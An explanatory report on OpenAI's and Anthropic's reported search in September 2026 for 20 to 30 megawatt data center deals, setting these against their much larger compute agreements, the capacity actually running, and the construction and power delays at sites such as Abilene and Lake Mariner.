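# OpenAI and Anthropic's search for 20 to 30 megawatt data center deals in September 2026

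## What 20 to 30 megawatts of data center capacity is

Citing people familiar with the talks, CNBC reported on September 18, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for data center deployments of 20 to 30 megawatts. Over the previous year, the two companies had announced agreements ranging from hundreds of megawatts to gigawatts. Smaller deployments can bring work online sooner, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals* (Santos, 2026).

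A data center is one or more buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. The industry measures its size in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, or gigawatts (GW), which are 1,000 MW each. One gigawatt can power about a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. At that rate, 25 MW could power about 25,000 homes.

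### Power as the measure

Power is a steadier measure of a data center's size than the number of chips, which supply the compute (the processing that trains and runs AI models). New generations of chips arrive every year or two and differ widely in speed and electricity use, while a site's power supply changes much more slowly. Power supply also largely determines where anyone can build, which is why Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats power as the most important thing to know about a site.

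Power also determines the cooling a data center needs, because the machines turn the electricity they use into heat. A rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, commonly draws about 10 kilowatts in an ordinary data center. An Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips, a little over two meters tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

A site's power can mean its IT load or its total load. IT load is the power the computers draw, including storage and networking. Total load adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For a data center running Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load, Epoch AI estimates that the servers need 1.53 times the power of the AI chips inside them. The switches and management machines between servers add 14 percent, and cooling and the rest of the building add 40 percent to that total. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for each watt the chips draw (1.53 × 1.14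 × 1.4). A site with 25 MW in total would have about 18 MW of IT load, of which the AI chips would draw about 10 MW.

The last of those factors varies most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance.

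Neither Santos nor 李, who relayed CNBC's report for Chinese readers in *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, specifies whether the 20 to 30 MW is IT load or total load. IT load seems more likely, since that is the part a tenant can use for its own machines. If it is total load, the usable capacity is up to 30 percent smaller.

### From announcement to use

Data center capacity reported in a headline may be at any of several stages. A company can announce capacity based on a letter of intent, which may not be binding. A signed contract comes next, then construction. The site is energized once it is connected to a working power supply, and it is in use only when the chips are installed and running jobs.

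The Monarch campus in West Virginia shows how much capacity can differ between the early stages. In March 2026 Nscale (2026), a London company that rents out AI computing, announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW there. Microsoft withdrew during the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*, and Anthropic took about 460 MW instead. That is the capacity of the first of three buildings, and Capelouto (2026), in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*, reported a 2027 target for bringing it online.

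A large data center site's capacity depends on the date, and construction milestones can make the site seem closer to operating than it is. When the developer Crusoe said it had "topped off" the eighth building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it meant that the structural frame was up, The Information pointed out, but the chips were still to come. In March 2026, Epoch AI recorded that the site's third and fourth buildings looked complete but were not fully operational.

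Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose chips SpaceXAI owns, went through these stages unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that work on a former Electrolux building began in April 2024 and that the site had 35 MW of IT load by August 11, 139 MW by early September and 340 MW by July 2025. Capacity then fell to 268 MW for a time in the autumn, while the operator was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers and had yet to connect a third substation. The site took about three and a half months to reach 35 MW, slightly more than the deals in CNBC's report, but most builders take longer.

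### Training and inference

AI companies use this capacity mainly for training, the computation that produces a model, and inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Training a large model usually takes many chips in constant communication, which favors a single big site. Inference can often run on smaller clusters in more places, so a block of 20 or 30 MW is more obviously useful for inference.

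Forecasters expect inference to become a larger workload than training. The real estate firm JLL, whose figures Santos cites, put inference at 9 percent of data center workloads in 2025 and training at 14 percent, with ordinary computing making up the rest. JLL projects 37 percent for inference and 13 percent for training by 2030. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* projects more than 90 GW for inference and more than 60 GW for training in 2030. Inference is nearly three times the size of training in JLL's forecast and about one and a half times in McKinsey's.

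### Who supplies capacity, and what the contract covers

OpenAI and Anthropic typically rent data center capacity, sometimes from a hyperscaler that owns everything. Measured AI's *Microsoft's Monarch Option* describes this arrangement at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the land, buildings, chips and network and devotes them to one customer. That customer is Anthropic. A neocloud is a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nscale, for example, originally planned to build, own and run the Monarch campus, and Microsoft would have owned nothing. A colocation landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the machines.

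One deployment can involve several of these companies. The neocloud Nebius agreed in August 2026 to lease space for Nvidia hardware at the landlord Vantage's campus in Newport, Wales, according to Capacity. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Credit is one reason to use an intermediary. Lenders reportedly offered OpenAI's projects materially better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware.

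A "25 MW deal" can be either a lease of powered space or a cloud contract. Under a lease, the customer pays for a building with electricity and cooling and must find the chips separately. A cloud contract also includes the chips and the work of running them.

Data center capacity costs much more with chips than without. Anthropic's contract with Nscale includes chips and costs $45 billion over six years for 460 MW, or about $16 million per megawatt per year. The blog post *AI Data Center Deals* gives a Louisiana project as an example of a lease. Hut 8 provides the energy infrastructure, Fluidstack manages the cluster and Anthropic runs its models. The lease covers 245 MW of IT load for 15 years at $7 billion, or about $1.9 million per megawatt per year. At those rates, 25 MW would cost about $400 million a year with chips and about $48 million a year as powered space. The comparison is rough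 because the blog is a secondary source and electricity and overhead may be counted differently in the two prices.

Still, one would expect a gap of this kind given the cost of the hardware. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT load costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, 25 MW would cost about $950 million, including $650 million for servers and networking. The planning documents for Monarch show a similar split, with $47 billion of a $71 billion total going to chips. Contract length probably explains much of the remaining difference, since a supplier has to recover the price of chips in far fewer years than the price of a building.

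Mixed forms exist as well. Nscale's letter of intent with Microsoft combined a multi-year term of compute services with a long-term data center lease.

### From megawatts to chips

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which it described as having more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 20 to 30 MW would power roughly 15,000 to 22,000 chips.

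The 1.4 kilowatts covers each chip's share of the servers and networking. It probably excludes cooling, because Epoch AI interprets Anthropic's 300 MW as IT load. Epoch AI's own estimate for the site is 340 MW of IT load and about 230,000 chips. If the 20 to 30 MW in the news also has to cover cooling, the range drops to about 10,500 to 15,700 chips.

Newer chips draw more power, which lowers the count further. The chips at Colossus 1 are mostly H100s and H200s, from Nvidia's Hopper generation. The next generation is Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300 systems, followed by Vera Rubin. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, put a rack of 72 chips at 120 to 140 kilowatts for the GB200 and GB300 and at 180 to 220 kilowatts for Vera Rubin. With Epoch AI's 14 percent added for networking, a 200-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack works out at 3.2 kilowatts per chip. The Next Web (2026)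 reported that the original plan for Monarch had about 430,000 Vera Rubin chips for 1.35 GW, or 3.1 kilowatts each, so the 1.35 GW is very likely IT load too.

| Chips, and what the megawatts cover | Power per chip | Chips in 20 MW | Chips in 30 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 mix, IT load | 1.4 kW | 14,700 | 22,000 |
| Colossus 1 mix, total load | 1.9 kW | 10,500 | 15,700 |
| GB200 or GB300, IT load | 2.1 kW | 9,700 | 14,600 |
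| Vera Rubin, IT load | 3.1 kW | 6,400 | 9,600 |

Operators have some control over how much power their chips draw. Nvidia gives Vera Rubin two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts per chip, and the higher one raises a rack's draw by about 20 percent but its speed by less. Chu and colleagues note that several hyperscalers and AI labs already run their chips below the maximum, partly because power is short. An IT load of 30 MW would support about 10,500 Vera Rubin chips at 180 kilowatts per rack, or about 8,600 at 220 kilowatts.

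A megawatt powers fewer Vera Rubin chips than GB200 chips, but each Vera Rubin chip performs about 3.5 times as many low-precision operations per second, so the total per megawatt is a little over twice as high. Sites already running show a smaller gain from newer chips. Epoch AI measures their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed. At the ratio of computing to power it finds for Colossus 1, 25 MW of IT load supplies about 20,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio for Abilene, which has newer chips, the same load supplies about 31,000.

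The gain in inference may be larger than peak speed suggests. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises up to 25 times the performance per watt for the GB300 over the Hopper generation when running leading open models. That is a manufacturer's best case, but it suggests that a small site's value for inference depends heavily on its chips.

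A site of this size is small compared with the large agreements. One gigawatt equals about 40 sites of 25 MW, and Anthropic's 460 MW contract with Nscale equals about 18. The New Carlisle campus has 1,037 MW of IT load, equal to about 41 such sites. The 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database average 157 MW.

Deployments of this size are also hard for outsiders to confirm. Epoch AI finds sites mainly through news, permits and satellite images. It says it misses many below 100 MW, which together could provide a significant amount of compute. As of December 2026, it estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity.

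## The large agreements of 2025 and 2026

### OpenAI and Stargate

OpenAI's commitment to very large sites began on January 21, 2025, when it announced Stargate. This new company intended to invest $500 billion in US AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). Its partners included the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. By July, OpenAI was describing the commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW of capacity. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), put the company's 2024 capacity at 0.6 GW, so Stargate alone was to be about 17 times as large.

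In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW for more than $300 billion over five years. In September OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites, chosen from over 300 proposals, and put Stargate's planned capacity at nearly 7 GW. Most of that was to come from three Oracle sites in Texas, New Mexico and Wisconsin, which together with a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene could supply over 5.5 GW. SoftBank's two sites, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. In October OpenAI signed a $250 billion agreement with Microsoft. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this agreement covers about 7 GW.

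On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW of computing capacity, a milestone it had set for 2029, and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. The announcement, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), does not break the total down by site. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), the 10 GW consisted of signed contracts, and Stargate had by then become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data center plans.

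Very little of this capacity was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published twelve days before the announcement, lists seven US sites with over 9 GW planned, of which 0.6 GW was operating, all at Abilene. Epoch AI projected that five of the other sites would be completed in late 2028 and had no date for Lordstown. OpenAI had decided against expanding at Abilene and moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

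OpenAI justified the scale mainly by its revenue. Friar wrote that between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW to about 1.9 GW while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She concluded that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The figures are consistent with that view, but also with OpenAI buying capacity as its sales rose. Her stronger argument seems to be that suppliers need commitments years in advance, so a company that expects to grow has to sign before the demand exists. Friar added that OpenAI limited its risk by partnering rather than owning and by committing money in stages.

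Training was another reason for large sites. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its latest model in April 2026, at Abilene.

### Georgia and Ohio

On July 22, 2026, OpenAI announced a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, near Savannah, that it is designing and developing itself instead of leasing from an operator. The utility Georgia Power is to supply 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). OpenAI hoped that leading the design and financing would speed up construction and reduce the cost, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. The project was at an early stage when it was announced, and OpenAI acknowledged that it still had to settle the phasing, design, financing and operating model.

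County leaders valued the project at $20 billion, according to W.Media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026), while The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre, and a charm offensive* puts the cost at more than $30 billion. Chips would cost extra. Epoch AI's cost model implies roughly $27 billion to $32 billion, without chips, for a site drawing 3.2 GW in total, which is closer to the higher figure.

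On August 17 OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for a larger site in Pike County, Ohio, with about 8 GW of IT load on and around a former uranium plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026), the plans include at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, which is probably why some reports call the site a 10 GW campus.

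OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, largely using equipment the utility AEP already has in place. The remaining 90 percent needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction is due to continue through 2032. SiliconANGLE puts the cost of the planned power plant at $33 billion and the lines at $4.2 billion. The whole development still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

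OpenAI will pay rent only as finished capacity becomes available. If construction runs late, SB Energy loses rent, but OpenAI still goes without the compute. Nvidia agreed to provide credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW, which should make it easier for SB Energy to borrow. The guarantee is worth $105 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI and Nvidia join forces for new enormous Ohio data center*. Press reports during the negotiations had put it at up to $250 billion.

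Even on schedule, neither Georgia nor Ohio would give OpenAI any capacity before 2028.

### Anthropic as cloud customer and tenant

Anthropic began with the large cloud companies. In October 2025 it signed a contract with Google for up to one million TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for "tens of billions of dollars". Soon afterwards Amazon announced that it had activated nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, the collaboration behind the New Carlisle campus in Indiana. In November Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on US data centers with the developer Fluidstack. The first sites, in Texas and New York, were to open during 2026, but their capacity was unclear. Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* covers the plan and both earlier deals.

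Jack Gold and Sid Nag, two analysts who spoke to Fierce Network, thought Anthropic mainly wanted control over its costs and supply. Its October 2026 IPO prospectus supports this view. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

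Under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and partners run dedicated facilities for it. It commits to the building early and delays the larger spending on chips. The first such facility opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), and Fluidstack is one of the providers. The 245 MW Hut 8 site in Louisiana has a similar division of work.

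The chips for such sites can be financed separately. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion for a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. In July 2026, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced about $35 billion of this debt through other companies' filings, including $29 billion guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom.

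Anthropic also kept adding cloud contracts. In April 2026 it announced that Google and Broadcom would provide about 3.5 GW from 2027. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, called this "our biggest computing commitment yet", according to BlockPort's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. Two weeks later came a ten-year Amazon agreement for up to 5 GW, which Inter Capital lists at over $100 billion.

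Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic committed to $30 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud in November 2025, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's IPO filing gives a minimum of $44.9 billion for Microsoft and a term that begins in November 2026, a year after that commitment. Anthropic can cancel any part that Microsoft has not delivered.

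The SpaceX contract of May 2026 differs on both counts. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic did not have to wait for construction. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month and that a spokesperson confirmed the figures. SpaceX's prospectus gives a term through May 2029, which would bring the total to about $45 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors note that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave if it finds something cheaper, but SpaceX can also take the capacity back within three months, so Anthropic could not rely on it as it could on a 15-year lease.

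### Preliminary leases and reported talks

Other agreements were less firm in the summer of 2026. On June 11 The Information reported that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centers with more than 1 GW of combined capacity, and had discussed having Google guarantee the rent. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*, relayed the report for Reuters. Google declined to comment, and Anthropic did not immediately respond. If the total was only slightly above 1 GW, the sites averaged about 80 MW or less, and Anthropic was already considering fairly small sites three months before CNBC's report, at least for capacity it would manage itself.

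The chip maker AMD agreed to sell Anthropic up to 2 GW of its most powerful chips and to invest up to $5 billion in the company. The two companies planned to have the hardware running in 2027 but had not yet chosen the data centers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. The deal did not include a building or power for the chips.

The talks with Meta were at an earlier stage. In July The New York Times cited three sources who said that Anthropic might rent capacity from Meta for $10 billion over two years and wanted the option to cancel early. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reported that the talks could still fall through.

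According to press reports that relied on unnamed sources, the Nscale deal of August 2026, for about 460 MW in West Virginia, was a signed contract. Nscale told ITPro that it could not confirm the details, and Anthropic had not responded. A person familiar with the matter told Capelouto that Google had also negotiated for capacity at the site but dropped out after reviewing its own computing needs and spending.

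The table lists Anthropic's main US agreements up to August 2026. The prices for the three large clouds come from the later filing and include amendments.

| Supplier and date | Size | Price | Promised start | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2025 | — | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 | Signed | Sean |
| Fluidstack, November 2025 | — | $50 billion | During 2026 | Announced plan | Fierce Network |
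| Google cloud, March 2026 | — | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 | Signed | Sean |
| Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | Undisclosed | 2027 | Signed | Inter Capital |
| CoreWeave, April 2026 | — | $6.8 billion (reported) | Later in 2026 | Signed | Cape Fear Advisors, BlockPort |
| Amazon, April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | At least $110 billion | May 2026 | Signed | Sean, Inter Capital |
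| SpaceX, May 2026 | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion a month | Already running | Signed, 90-day notice | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Various US landlords, June 2026 | Over 1 GW | — | — | Preliminary | Babu |
| TeraWulf (Kentucky), July 2026 filing | About 401 MW | — | 2027 to 2028 | Signed, 20 years | Cape Fear Advisors |
| AMD, summer 2026 | Up to 2 GW of chips | — | 2027 | Signed, sites undecided | *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* |
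| Meta, July 2026 | — | $10 billion over two years | — | Early talks | SiliconANGLE |
| Nscale, August 2026 | About 460 MW | $45 billion over six years | Late 2027 | Signed, according to sources | The Next Web |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because some deals cover chips and others cover the buildings that may hold them. The totals in the prospectus also overlap. Global Data Center Hub found that by June 30, 2026, Anthropic had committed to buying at least $265.6 billion or so from its suppliers, compared with $54.6 billion when 2025 ended. Signed leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Each measure grew about fivefold or more in six months. By November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

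### Capacity in hand

The two companies had far less capacity than their agreements suggest. OpenAI put its own capacity at about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The usual figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW, comes from an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI told its investors that it had a lead over Anthropic, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. BlockPort appears to be mistaken in citing Anthropic as the source of the 1.4 GW figure.

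Independent evidence suggests that the estimate is plausible, although OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the Amazon campus in Indiana alone had over 600 MW of IT load in late 2025, and Anthropic was also renting Google and Nvidia chips elsewhere. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure, however. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, whereas 1.4 GW would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Its model gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

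22V Research (2026) gave a higher estimate for Anthropic, 2 GW at the start of 2026. The two estimates may measure different things. Epoch AI thinks the 1.4 GW is most likely IT load, and cooling and other overhead would bring it to between 1.7 and 2.0 GW. 22V Research compiled its figure from public deals and cautioned that the timing could be imprecise.

OpenAI also estimated in its memo that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI expected its own capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts within a year, according to Quartz (2026), and 30 GW by 2030. The forecast for Anthropic may already be too low. In September, 22V Research reported that Broadcom expected demand from Anthropic of 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, well above the 3.5 GW announced in April.

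### Growth in demand during 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than it could add capacity. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April 2026, according to BlockPort. The number of customers spending over $1 million a year rose from about 500 in February to more than 1,000 in April. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third.

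The run rate thus more than tripled in a little over three months, while OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's capacity would take all of 2026 to grow two to three times. Revenue is an imperfect measure of the need for compute, because prices change and better chips and software can serve more requests per megawatt. But Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" and had underestimated its needs in the past, as Global Data Center Hub reported.

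Shortly after the SpaceX deal, Anthropic raised customers' usage limits for its API and its coding tool, Claude Code, according to SiliconANGLE. The timing suggests that a shortage of capacity had been restricting how much customers could use them.

OpenAI's growth picked up later in the year. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra, and reached an annualized $40 billion in July. By mid-August, annualized revenue was 35 percent higher than at the start of the quarter, and 20 million people a week were using its coding and work products. That summer, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had to make "hard decisions" about which models to train and which products to expand. He doubted the shortage would ease soon.

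More large contracts could not close the gap quickly. Anthropic typically arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. On that schedule, capacity ordered in September 2026 would arrive between September 2027 and March 2028.

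## Why large projects ran late

Ordering 12 to 18 months ahead works only if builders finish on schedule. Of 110 data centers due to open in 2025, 26 percent ran late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Late buildings explain only a small part of OpenAI and Anthropic's capacity shortage in September 2026, because most of the capacity in their agreements was not due until 2027 or later.

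### What a large site needs before it can run

A developer first needs land with access to power and fiber-optic cable, then zoning approval, building permits, and environmental permits. In the US, states hold most of the authority over permits. Some projects also need an environmental impact statement, a full federal review that still takes more than two years, according to Deloitte.

Securing power is usually the hardest step. A contractor told Construction Dive that a site with good land and fiber still stalls if the utility cannot commit to a firm date. In August 2026, proposed US data centers totaling roughly 600 GW were still looking for power, and only 183 GW had signed construction or supply agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. The 600 GW probably includes many duplicates because, as Goldman Sachs notes, developers often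 apply in several regions at once.

The wait depends largely on whether existing power plants and transmission lines can supply the site. At Muskie, the developer TeraWulf's site in Kentucky, the utility can start delivering the first 500 MW in 2028, but the next 500 MW needs a new gas plant (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). TeraWulf expects regulators to approve the plant by mid-2027 and expects it to be ready in 2031, though it hopes to get some of the power in 2029. Transmission lines can also limit supply. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that Abilene could grow to 20 buildings, but the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until new lines were ready, which would take several years, according to The Information.

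A developer can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will do this with natural gas, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs. Many developers treat on-site gas as a temporary supply until they can connect to the grid, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*.

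Gas power equipment was also in short supply. By December 2025, buyers of large turbines faced waits of five to seven years, and makers of small ones had almost nothing left to sell before 2028. The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, will use piston engines instead. Its air permit lists 620 engines totaling about 2.58 GW, according to Cleanview. The site needs about 2 GW, so the extra engines presumably allow for maintenance and breakdowns. Satellite images from mid-April 2026 showed five buildings under construction there but no generators.

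Sites also need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from the grid or an on-site plant to the computers. Transformers that connect generators to high-voltage lines take more than three years on average to arrive. An OpenAI manager told The Information in September 2025 that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers.

Skilled workers are scarce too. In a 2025 Deloitte survey, 63 percent of respondents from the data center industry called the shortage of skilled labor their top challenge.

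Once a building has a roof, crews install the electrical and cooling equipment and then the chips. This stage can take longer than it appears from outside. At Abilene, the third building appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment by mid-January 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that it did not start running until late May. Epoch AI also estimates that installing the 50,000 chips in the first building took about three months. Chips were probably not the main shortage, since BNEF, an energy research firm, found that manufacturers were on course to make more than enough to meet demand.

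Developers have to pay for much of this long before they collect rent. In November 2026, TeraWulf was about a year from its first delivery to Anthropic at a site in Hawesville, Kentucky. It had secured more than 80 percent of the equipment with long delivery times, but still had to borrow most of the remaining construction cost. Borrowing for such projects got harder that autumn. In one week of October, shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell 23.6 percent and some of its bonds traded at distressed prices, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's site in Milam County, Texas, postponed or shelved its plan to go public. These events came too late to explain delays before September, but they could cause new ones.

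### Abilene

In December 2025, The Information reported that all 1.2 GW at Abilene should be ready by mid-2026. On September 10, 2026, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings. Those six had 618 MW of IT load, or 75 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. With cooling and other overhead, that is about 0.9 GW of the 1.2 GW.

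Magouyrk gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that they started running around November 1, assuming the eighth building would take as long as the third had from the same stage of construction. The whole site was therefore more than two months behind in September and probably finished about four months late.

Oracle and OpenAI do not appear to have given a reason for the delay. Satellite images suggest that it came from work inside the buildings rather than from the power supply. The on-site gas plant looked complete in March and the main substation by late July. At that point, the last four buildings had roofs but still needed equipment.

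Abilene was nevertheless quick for its size. The first building started running about 16 months after crews began clearing land. An existing 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and since expanded, helped because it could power the first two buildings while work on a larger substation continued. In Epoch AI's data, large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

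### The other Stargate sites

The other six US Stargate sites had no capacity running in April 2026. The sites in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas still had none in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. The New Mexico site was still under construction in mid-September and was projected to be finished in late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

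That does not make them late, since construction at all six began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The developer Vantage planned to hand over Shackelford's first building in late 2026, and filings for Milam County gave October 2026 for its first building. A handover only lets the tenant start moving in, so even on schedule, neither building would necessarily have run AI models by the end of 2026.

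The clearest sign of a delay is at SoftBank's two sites, Milam County and Lordstown, Ohio. OpenAI had said they could reach 1.5 GW by about March 2027, though it did not commit to that date. Epoch AI does not expect Milam to be complete until late 2028, and its spring images showed no large-scale data center construction at Lordstown. If Epoch AI is right, the two sites will reach their planned size at least a year and a half later than OpenAI suggested.

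A project in New Mexico may be the next to run late. In September 2026, Oracle reportedly warned others involved that the site's power supply could be delayed, but maintained that the site would still open on schedule.

Of the 9 GW or more planned at Stargate's seven US sites, about 0.9 GW was running in September 2026 and about 0.3 GW, all at Abilene, was overdue. The remaining 8 GW or so was not yet due. Even if every builder had kept to schedule, OpenAI would have had only about 1.2 GW from them that month.

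### Anthropic's sites

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest site that serves Anthropic, grew from over 600 MW of IT load in late 2025 to 910 MW by September 2026 and 1,037 MW by October 19, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

Anthropic's own projects started much smaller. Fluidstack (2025) expected the sites it was building for Anthropic in New York and Texas to come online "throughout 2026". The New York site is Lake Mariner, a former coal plant on Lake Ontario where TeraWulf is putting up three buildings for Fluidstack. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* puts their total IT load at 378 MW and describes Anthropic as the likely user.

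TeraWulf expected to energize the first of these buildings, the 42 MW CB-3, by mid-May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CB-3 was running by the end of that month, but TeraWulf (2026) reported that it completed delivery of the building in early July. TeraWulf's figure of 102 MW earning revenue at Lake Mariner also includes capacity outside the three Fluidstack buildings that Epoch AI counts.

TeraWulf aimed to energize the second building, the 168 MW CB-4, in the third quarter. In August the company still planned to switch on the first of the building's four halls in late September. By early November two halls had power and equipment, and the other two were due by the end of the year. TeraWulf may therefore have started the building on time, but it did not finish it in the third quarter.

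The third building, CB-5, also has 168 MW and slipped by about a quarter. TeraWulf had planned to energize it by the end of 2026, but in August it moved the first hall to early January, and it now expects the whole building to be online by the end of March. StatementDog's *TeraWulf Inc. (WULF) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* quotes the company as calling this an "updated customer aligned schedule". TeraWulf also said it was working with Fluidstack and Google to have the building ready when the hardware arrives. That could mean the customers needed more time to supply the chips, but the company could also have been playing down slow construction. Epoch AI had already expected a delay of about three months, based on the pace of the second building and on other sites such as Abilene.

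In September 2026, ten months after the Fluidstack announcement, Lake Mariner was supplying Anthropic with about 42 MW, not much more than one of the deployments in CNBC's report.

Anthropic's 460 MW at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia is due in 2027, so it was not late either. The risk is that Nscale, the builder, fails to finance the campus or misses the delivery deadline. Anthropic could then end the contract, according to 정. The Financial Times concluded that AI companies in a hurry had come to rely on inexperienced suppliers without checking carefully enough whether those suppliers could raise the money and build.

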